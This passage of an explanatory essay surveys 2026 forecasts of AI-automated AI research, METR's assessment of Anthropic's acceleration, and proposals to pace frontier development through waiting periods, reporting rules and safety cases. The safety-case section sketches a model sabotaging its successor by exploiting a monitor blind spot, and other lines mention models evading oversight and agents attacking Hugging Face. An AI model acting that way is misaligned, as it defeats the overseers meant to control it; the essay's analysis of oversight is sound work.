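The largest change came on 10 November 2026, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. The term means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The paper also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This second milestone is as broad as Bostrom's superintelligence but may be easier to reach, since an AI would only have to be slightly better than the best experts.

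Their main evidence was a report in which METR, a non-profit evaluator, found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model. They don't yet know why the model was wrong.

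They also tried several simple extrapolations. One extends the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing promising experiments, and gives July or September 2027. Another extends employees' estimates of how much AI helps them and gives mid-2028. The rest give dates in 2027. The methods share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If the figures from inside Anthropic are too high, most of these dates are too early.

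### How a definition moves a date

Other forecasters give much later dates, partly because they are predicting different events. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming it arrives by then, the median forecast was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters.

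The forecasting website Metaculus has two questions on when general AI will arrive. "Weakly general" AI has to pass a text-based Turing test, a language test, a school mathematics test and a test on an old video game. The "first general AI system" has to pass a longer Turing test and assemble a model car, and its makers have to announce it publicly. The second question could therefore stay open even after a company had secretly automated all its research with software that can't do physical work.

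In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI scientists about automation. Katja Grace and colleagues published the answers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Some respondents estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while others estimated when machines could fully take over every occupation.

| Forecast | When made | Event | Condition | Central estimate |
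|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI researchers worth more than the best human team | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system, including the model car | None | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Science continues without major disruption | 2047 |
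| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI better than strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | It arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | Machines able to take over every occupation | Science continues without major disruption | 2116 |

The two AI Impacts questions describe nearly the same technology, since an occupation is made up of tasks, but the answers are 69 years apart. The survey assigned people to the questions at random, so the gap is most likely due to the wording.

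The date a person forecasts can depend on how the milestone is defined, even if their underlying view stays the same. Suppose someone thinks that each of 100 office occupations has a 50% chance of being automated in any three-year period, starting at the end of 2026, and that the occupations are independent. Half of them should be automated by the end of 2029 and nine-tenths by the end of 2036, while the median date for the last of the 100 is around mid-2048. This person's dates for "most jobs" and "every job" are therefore almost two decades apart.

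Forecast dates also depend on the conditions attached to them. The experts' median of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. With an 80% chance of that, the year by which AGI is as likely as not must be later than 2050. Müller and Bostrom similarly excluded from their averages the 4% of respondents who said that AI would never have a 50% chance of doing most professions.

Definitions do not explain every difference in the table. Outperforming top experts at virtually all tasks is about as demanding a milestone as the institute's AGI. Lifland and colleagues think AI has roughly an even chance of reaching it before 2028, but the institute's experts put their milestone more than 20 years later. The word "every" might explain some of that gap, and so might timing, since the experts answered before METR's report appeared. But most of it looks like a real disagreement about how fast AI will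 improve. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

### What companies report about automated research

The earliest of these milestones concern AI research, where there is some direct evidence, most of it from the companies themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The same month, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Earlier in the year, Anthropic published figures on code and productivity, as The Decoder reported.

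All the figures in this table are self-reported:

| Measure | Result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings |
| Code per Anthropic developer, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times as much as before coding agents | Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity |
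| Employees' median estimate of their output with Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 4 times | 130 people answered, and Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower |
| Employees' estimate with the best internal model, October 2026 | About 12 times | The figure comes from informal polls on Slack |
| OpenAI's research intern, September 2026 | Tasks of a few days | People had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks of 4–8 hours |

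The rise from 1% to 26% is fast, but its effect on the pace of research could be modest. If Claude did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about a third faster. Any larger speed-up has to come from the help AI gives people with the work they still lead. The tasks Claude leads first are also probably the easiest to hand over, so handing over the next quarter of the work may take longer.

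Self-reports of productivity can be badly wrong. In early 2025 METR ran a controlled trial with 16 experienced programmers, who took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools were much weaker than today's, so the trial is weak evidence about present productivity, but it is a good reason to distrust people's own estimates. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a similar experiment with AI researchers would be extremely informative but hard to organise.

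In July 2026 outside researchers published two case studies of whether AI can do open-ended research on its own (Kirgis and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A second run of one study with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result. Two cases can't support a success rate, and newer models have appeared since. But the cases suggest that the difficulty had moved from writing the code to judging what is worth finding out, which is the skill that the forecast for 2027 extrapolates.

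### Whether Anthropic's progress has doubled

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous models, has a threshold for the feedback loop. The threshold is met when the company observes or expects two years of ordinary progress in one year, can plausibly attribute a substantial part of the gain to automated research, and the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that doubling the pace of progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity. With the crowding exponent of 0.6 from the growth model, research labour would have to more than triple to double the pace of progress.

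In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that any sustained speed-up was below a factor of two, and it was fairly confident that causes other than AI explained the faster progress of 2025. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) disputed this. METR had seen an unredacted version of the report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. The data are too noisy for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to mean much. METR thought it plausible that the company's models had crossed the twofold threshold by 15 July, though most of the researchers on both sides leaned against that.

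METR published a wider study the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They examined test scores, training data and spending on computing power, and held about 15 interviews. METR accepted no payment except free use of Anthropic's models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the speedup might be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

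The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included all developers' models, it got 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models.

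This is a before-and-after comparison of one company, so something other than AI might have caused the change. METR was confident that the cause was not faster growth in computing power. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but METR did not think they could have sustained it for so long (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. It also warned that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026, in Spanish). If normal progress were 30% faster than it was then, a speed-up factor of 1.9 would fall to about 1.5.

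The report is the best evidence available on the feedback loop, but readers can't check most of it. Anthropic had the right to redact it and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a reply printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that the details would give competitors a "roadmap" for going faster. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis. His reason for withholding the details is plausible, but Anthropic is preparing to sell shares and also gains from a report that it is pulling ahead.

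The employee polls, which METR called very weak evidence, fit badly with it. If the polls are right, a twelvefold rise in productivity made Anthropic's progress only about 1.7 times as fast, so each doubling of research labour sped progress up by just 16%. That would mean severe bottlenecks, perhaps in computing power for experiments, and would make an intelligence explosion less likely. More probably, employees overestimated the help they were getting, or the gains have not yet shown up in the test scores.

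On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had now met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in the safety report for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. As Zinner points out, the statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of research. Acting on expectations makes sense because test scores lag behind the research that produces them. The filing does not give the forecasts behind the decision, so it adds little independent evidence to METR's.

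### Why the usual measures cannot confirm an explosion

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study. Whether the acceleration will compound is still unknown. A doubled pace might be the start of an intelligence explosion, a single step up to a new steady rate, or a temporary gain that fades.

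Ord explains that present growth rates can't settle whether growth will explode, because that depends on the whole course of the curve. Weak growth now can be followed by much stronger growth later, or the reverse. If each 1% rise in ability currently speeds up improvement by more than 1%, that is only limited evidence for an explosion. Near the borderline, measurement noise is far larger than the difference between the two outcomes.

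In the models of Cunningham and colleagues, a real speed-up can occur without an explosion. In their example, a loop too weak to sustain itself still multiplies the original gain by two and a half. So METR's finding does not refute their rough estimate that today's loops are too weak to sustain themselves. A better test would be whether the speed-up keeps growing when computing power and staff grow at their old rates. Lifland and colleagues allow for an AI speed-up of 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November. That would be a steep rise, but two uncertain estimates are weak evidence of a trend.

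The Epoch Capabilities Index also can't show how many times more able one model is than another. Epoch AI, the research institute behind it, estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, so that models that never took the same test can share a scale. It set the units by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026, but nobody can say whether its 17-point lead over GPT-5 represents 10% more ability or ten times as much. As with chess ratings, a steady rise in scores could therefore count as either exponential or linear growth in ability.

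Public data also show less sign of acceleration than private data. Epoch's best scores have risen by a fairly steady 14 points a year since September 2024. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the blog thezvi, concedes that someone looking only at released models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The faster trend becomes clear only when METR adds Anthropic's unreleased models. An explosion could therefore be well under way inside a company before a public index showed it, but outsiders have no way to distinguish that from a company merely claiming to be ahead.

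METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of computer task that an AI model completes half the time, based on how long the tasks take skilled people. The first version combined three sets of tasks, from jobs of a few seconds to problems that experts can work on for eight hours, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. The horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. For Claude Mythos Preview, in spring 2026, it was at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks.

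Ord compares the time horizon to the average time a machine runs before it fails. If a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of work, a horizon of 16 hours means it completes 95.8% of one-hour tasks. A horizon ten times as long raises that to 99.6%, and another tenfold increase raises it to 99.96%. The horizon could become infinite simply because the model stopped making mistakes on this kind of task, and the model might still be bad at learning on the job or having new ideas. Explosive growth in the time horizon would therefore not necessarily mean an intelligence explosion.

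It is also unclear which time horizon matters for forecasting. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say they do not know what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They have started using estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers instead, which again raises the problem of self-reports.

Extrapolations of task length still influence serious forecasts. In September 2026, more than 20 researchers published a joint paper on the danger that AI progress could become uncontrollable. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have long warned about AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. According to the Brazilian magazine *Exame*, they wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. If a horizon of 16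 hours in March 2026 doubles every four months, it reaches 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work, around March 2028. But that is more than 60 times the upper limit of the range in which METR trusts its measurements. Both people who build these systems and people who fear them signed the paper, but their agreement does not make such a long extrapolation more reliable.

Ord would rather measure the generation time. METR's report gives a little information about it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, August–September and September–October 2026. The generation time may be longer than the month or two between models, because the training runs may have overlapped and nobody outside the company knows whether each model helped to build the next. If generations really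 were that short and still getting shorter, that would be much better evidence of an explosion than a high test score.

METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but said it had no confidence in this conclusion and that its view of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

### Evidence for merger

None of these measures is direct evidence about merger. Better AI might help to design brain implants, but it also makes the human partner slower by comparison. Evidence for merger would have to come from healthy users, since today's implants only restore lost abilities.

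A first step toward supporting Kurzweil's claim that machines can extend a person's own thinking would be an implant that lets people communicate well above the 10 bits a second they manage without one, in ordinary work as well as when moving a cursor. The most useful trial would give two groups of healthy people the same AI assistant, one through an implant and the other through a screen and keyboard. If both groups did equally well, the implant would have added nothing to the benefit of the assistant. If the implant group did much better, especially on problems that require a new idea, the claim would have its first real support.

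Such a trial may not happen for a long time, because an ethics committee would need good reason to allow brain surgery on healthy volunteers. A forecast of merger by 2045 therefore depends on medical approval and public demand as well as engineering, and AI benchmarks don't measure approval or demand.

### Evidence for succession

Succession has no agreed measure, and few people have put a date on it. Moravec suggested in 1989 that humanity had less than a hundred years left, and Musk has said that people may lose control of AI within ten years. Surveys have asked about risk rather than timing. In the early 1970s the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists and asked some of them about an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. Müller and Bostrom report that about half called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and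 a few called it overwhelming. Their own survey asked about an "existential catastrophe", which differs from succession because a benevolent AI could take humanity's place in power without causing one.

The best evidence of succession would be decisions and assets that people no longer direct, but these are hard to count. AI's share of decisions doesn't show whether people could take them back. A bank that leaves 40% of its decisions to AI and can't take them back without closing down is closer to succession than one where AI approves 99% of loans but a manager could change the rules tomorrow. Anthropic's index has the same limitation, because people can still stop a project that Claude leads under supervision. The company's warning to investors that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" is more relevant, because people have to be able to follow a process to direct it.

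AI systems generally cannot own property, so official statistics would show them owning no assets even if they decided how companies spent all their money. Researchers would instead have to look for firms and funds whose owners could no longer give instructions, replace the AI or withdraw their capital without ruinous loss. The share of income that goes to workers is a poor substitute because it would fall if AI did most paid work, even if people still owned the machines and governed the country.

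Human approval can also be a misleading sign of human control. An official who signs 999 of every 1,000 proposals from an AI system may agree with them or may have stopped reading. An auditor could test this by adding a few harmful proposals and counting how many the official rejects. If officials across many institutions approved most of the harmful ones, people would have lost much of their influence even though a person still signed every decision.

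## Plans to slow or supervise AI-driven AI research

Someone who expects an intelligence explosion has to plan for AI taking over AI research, which may happen before anyone outside the company developing it sees a new product. A company can finish a model, keep it private and use it to develop its successor. Rules that apply only at release would then take effect at least one generation late. Ord gives other reasons for concern. Automated research would probably speed up AI's abilities more than safety work or public debate. A single model with bad goals could corrupt every model it helped to build. And if each release were a huge jump, society could not learn from the harm done by moderately capable systems.

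In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse illustrate the pace of an intelligence explosion by imagining the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. In this scenario, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926 and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people cannot leave every such decision to a well-behaved superintelligence, because some, such as whether to let AI build its own successors, must be made before it exists.

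### How far a review falls behind

Developers keep improving their systems while a review is under way. If a measure of ability, such as the length of task an AI can complete, doubles every d months and a review takes m months, the newest system at the end of the review will score 2^(m/d) times as high as the one reviewed. Task length has recently doubled about every four months. At that pace, the newest system at the end of a two-month review could complete tasks about 1.4 times as long as the reviewed system could. If task length doubled every month, the ratio would be 4.

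| Delay | Doubling every year | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.03 | 1.08 | 1.4 |
| 2 months | 1.1 | 1.4 | 4 |
| 3 months | 1.2 | 1.7 | 8 |
| 1 year | 2 | 8 | 4,096 |

Few legislatures pass a law on a new technology within a year. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello.

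To close the gap, reviewers can demand safeguards strong enough for a system one or two doublings ahead, but they have to guess what that system will be able to do. Alternatively, the company can stop work until the reviewers finish, which delays the work for as long as the review takes.

### Calls to pace the frontier

In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to IFP, a think tank in Washington. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, quotes a comment that compares a pause to braking a car, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that the driver can't turn off. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the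 US frontier* defines pacing more broadly, as moderating when AIs above a specified level of ability appear in a country or worldwide. Under that definition, pacing could include a long halt.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI was playing a growing part in building its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought earlier calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show how alignment can fail, so he now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

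His plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step.

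Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that at a staff meeting days earlier he had discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about an intelligence explosion, because the loop of AI improving AI runs on models that a company uses internally.

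ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model on its own over safety concerns. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan account, he told companies to police themselves without a "cartel". A company can delay one model without permission, but it is much less likely to keep delaying if each delay helps its rivals.

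### Triggers, actors and checks

The instruments under discussion differ in what sets them off and in who can tell whether a company has complied.

| Instrument | Trigger | Who acts | How others can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for automated research | A measured or expected speed-up | The company | Risk reports and outside reviewers |
| Report on internal models | A fixed date or a serious incident | The company reports to a public agency | Whistleblowers, audits and fines |
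| Limit on monthly gains | Ability rises faster than allowed | The company slows its work, perhaps on a regulator's order | A common measure, which nobody has yet agreed |
| Waiting period | A new leading model finishes training | The company keeps the model out of capability research | Usage logs and embedded evaluators |
| Pause at a set level | A model reaches a specified ability | The company stops until it has better safeguards | Independent tests |
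| Safety case | A company plans a large training run | The company argues that the run is safe, and a reviewer decides | The reviewer examines the evidence |

### Company thresholds and pauses

In early policies, companies set thresholds and promised to stop if they reached them without adequate precautions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes commitments to halt development and deployment when a company's precautions are too weak for the risk. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic relies instead on safety roadmaps and published risk reports.

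This condition weakens the policy when the race is closest, which is also when companies are most tempted to take risks. Anthropic was therefore not committed to stopping when it announced in November that it had met its threshold for automated research.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous AI abilities, sets a higher threshold. The April 2025 version reserved its most serious level of AI research ability for a superhuman AI researcher, or for models that bring a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep this up for several months. The second test is slow to detect the danger, because at five times the 2024 pace, 15 months' worth of progress would happen during three months of confirmation.

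On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide thresholds to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each one. The first threshold would test whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). That is a sensible place to start, since OpenAI finds that monitoring gets harder as models improve. But the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

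### Reporting on models that stay inside

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act goes furthest in covering internal research. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks, normally every three months. If capability doubled every month, the newest model could be eight times as capable as the one in the last summary by the time the next summary was due.

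California's law defines a catastrophe by its harm, such as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. A company therefore does not trigger the law just by doubling the speed of its research, and it does not need state approval to use its AI models internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, broadly follows California's law but gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days.

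The European Union's code of practice is a voluntary way to comply with its AI Act. Signatories assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. But the Act mainly concerns models that companies put on the European market, so it might not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies these rules narrowly. It covers models the company has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", where the risk is that a model evades oversight. The company's stricter internal practices remain in its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) says goes beyond current legal requirements.

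thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game, and complains that Anthropic already writes one framework for California's law and a different one "for real". Reports will probably reveal honest mistakes more often than deliberate evasion. They are still worth requiring, since regulators who have never seen an internal assessment are unlikely to write good rules about internal research.

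### Speed limits and waiting periods

A limit on ability gained per month would slow the loop directly, but nobody has a good measure to base it on. OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it had to choose among ten equally likely options. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for shared measures in an essay on 22 November. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that he admits perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its models became much better researchers. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published scores, which come from its internal code.

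A waiting period does not require such a precise measure. On the day of OpenAI's proposal, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit would bar companies from using a new frontier model to improve future models for 60 to 90 days, and regulators could extend the wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait in the meantime.

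Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). The delayed neutrons that slowed the Chicago chain reaction are perhaps a closer comparison, because a wait sets a minimum time between generations of models. If each model had to wait 90 days before helping to build the next, there could be at most about four generations a year, each building on the last. By Ord's theorem, ability could then still grow very fast, but it could not become infinite at a finite date.

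The wait also has more effect as progress speeds up. If ability doubles every four months, a 14-day wait leaves researchers with a model only about 8% less able than the newest, so Anthropic's experiment will hardly slow the loop. With a 90-day wait, the newest model would be about 1.7 times as able as the one researchers use, or 8 times as able if ability doubled every month.

The rule would need a precise definition of a new frontier model. Otherwise a company could update one model continuously and claim that its training had never finished, or release a series of small improvements that each fell just short of the definition. Regulators could respond by counting cumulative gains, but they would then need a common measure of those gains, which the waiting period was supposed to make unnecessary.

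### Safety cases before training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to developing AI systems, including training them, as well as to deploying them. OpenAI called for safety cases in September 2026.

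A safety case for automated research might claim that a model will not sabotage its successor. The developer could support this by showing that the model lacks the skill, or that monitors would catch the sabotage. Suppose sabotage takes five actions and a monitor has a 50% chance of catching each. If the detections are independent, the model escapes detection only about 3% of the time. But if the model can exploit one blind spot that hides all five actions, the monitor gives almost no protection. A reviewer would therefore ask mainly for evidence that the monitor's failures are independent.

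Requiring a safety case makes the developer prove that its plan is safe, so regulators do not have to prove that it is dangerous. The main weakness is that the system does not exist before the training run, so the developer has to argue from smaller models. That argument is least reliable when a run brings a surprising jump in ability. Reviewers could partly correct for this by requiring a new safety case at set points during training.

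### Competition between companies and states

Anthropic has delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company two months ahead would lose more than two-thirds of its lead by waiting six weeks while its rivals continued. OpenAI similarly cites the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. A day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for Gemini's recent gains, so at least one rival was not slowing down.

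A law that delayed all companies equally would leave their order unchanged, which critics see as a benefit for the leaders. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei's company is winning the race and asks whether the industry should police itself. His point supports having public officials set the rules more than it supports having no rules. Amodei himself now asks Congress to act. He also wants states to remain free to go further and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. These requests suggest that he is not mainly seeking protection from the law.

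Democrats take control of Congress in January, but a bill would still need Donald Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Trump rejected the September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins". In China, the *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb the country's AI development, as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

If American companies alone slowed down, Chinese companies would gain on them. If the United States were nine months ahead and a speed limit cut its rate of progress by a third, a Chinese rival moving at the old American pace would catch up in 27 months. Amodei would protect the lead by restricting exports of advanced chips and preventing the theft of models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These measures could give American companies more time,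 but they also make cooperation harder, since China sees them as part of an effort to hold it back.

### Whether anyone could verify compliance

Large training runs need many chips and a great deal of electricity, which inspectors can look for. A company's internal use of AI is harder to detect because the same chips can serve customers in the morning and run research agents in the afternoon. To check that the company has observed a waiting period, someone has to read its logs and be confident that they are complete.

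Embedded evaluators could check whether a company is complying, but thezvi argues that Anthropic and OpenAI have not delivered the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect intellectual property. Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting parts of METR's recent study. Evaluators could keep the details secret and publish only whether the company had complied. The public would then have to trust the evaluators, which is easier if the company can't choose, pay or dismiss them.

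Neither the US nor China is likely to let the other's inspectors read its companies' logs. IFP recommends that the two governments use their AI dialogue to develop joint guidelines and prepare verification measures that a later agreement could build on. Monitoring large data centres would be a realistic first step. But it would miss improvements that need little computing power, which matter more as AI gets better at finding them.

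### The cost of delay

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so slowing down could lead to more deaths. If future AI would prevent ten million deaths a year, a one-year delay would mean ten million more deaths, or about one in 800 people now alive. Counting only present lives, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points. People who put that chance at 10% or more should consider this a small reduction, provided that the delay reduces the risk and doesn't just let a less careful developer take the lead.

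Part of the benefit would still arrive during a waiting period, because doctors and scientists could go on using existing models, which most of them are far from using fully. AI could also help with safety research in the time gained. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* describes an experiment on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, against 23% for two human researchers with a similar amount of time. Unlike that problem, however, much safety research has no score to improve.

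Narayanan and Kapoor make a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology*, published on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They argue that drastic measures against uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. This is a serious objection to an indefinite pause, which would do just as much harm if no explosion were coming, but a weaker one to a waiting period. If ability doubled only once a year, the newest models would be about 1.2 times as capable as those available to researchers after a 90-day wait, so the rule would do little harm if Narayanan and Kapoor were right.

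## Plans for a race to superintelligence, or for a ban

Even if AI research slows, it is still undecided who may eventually build superintelligence, or whether anyone may. Strategists and campaigners have given opposite answers, although many of them share the premise that superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage over all rivals. In what Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine, the builder can control superintelligence, so every state has reason to build it first or to stop the others. In the extinction doctrine, nobody can control it, so the builder loses along with everyone else and it hardly matters who builds it.

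### When a race is worth running

Most governments are unsure whether anyone could control superintelligence, so they have to weigh the risk of losing control against the risk of losing to a rival. Suppose a government has a 60% chance of winning if it races and no chance if it stays out. Without a race, its rival can work unhurriedly and has a 10% chance of losing control of its AI. The government values a world it leads at 1, a world its rival leads at some fraction of that, and a loss of control at 0. The table shows how low the value of a world led by the rival must be before racing makes sense.

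| Chance that the winner of a race loses control | Race only if the rival's leadership is worth less than |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0.43 |
| 80% | 0.15 |

If haste adds no danger, the government should race whenever it would rather lead than have its rival lead. If haste adds an 80% danger, the government should race only if its rival's leadership would leave almost nothing worth having. Two officials with the same opinion of China can therefore disagree about racing because they disagree about alignment.

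An agreement might be better than either choice. If both sides worked carefully and each had an even chance of finishing first, even a government that thought its rival's leadership as bad as a loss of control would do better than in a race with a 30% risk. But such a government would also be tempted to break the agreement in secret. Much of the dispute between the plans is about how to deal with that temptation.

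### The plan to win

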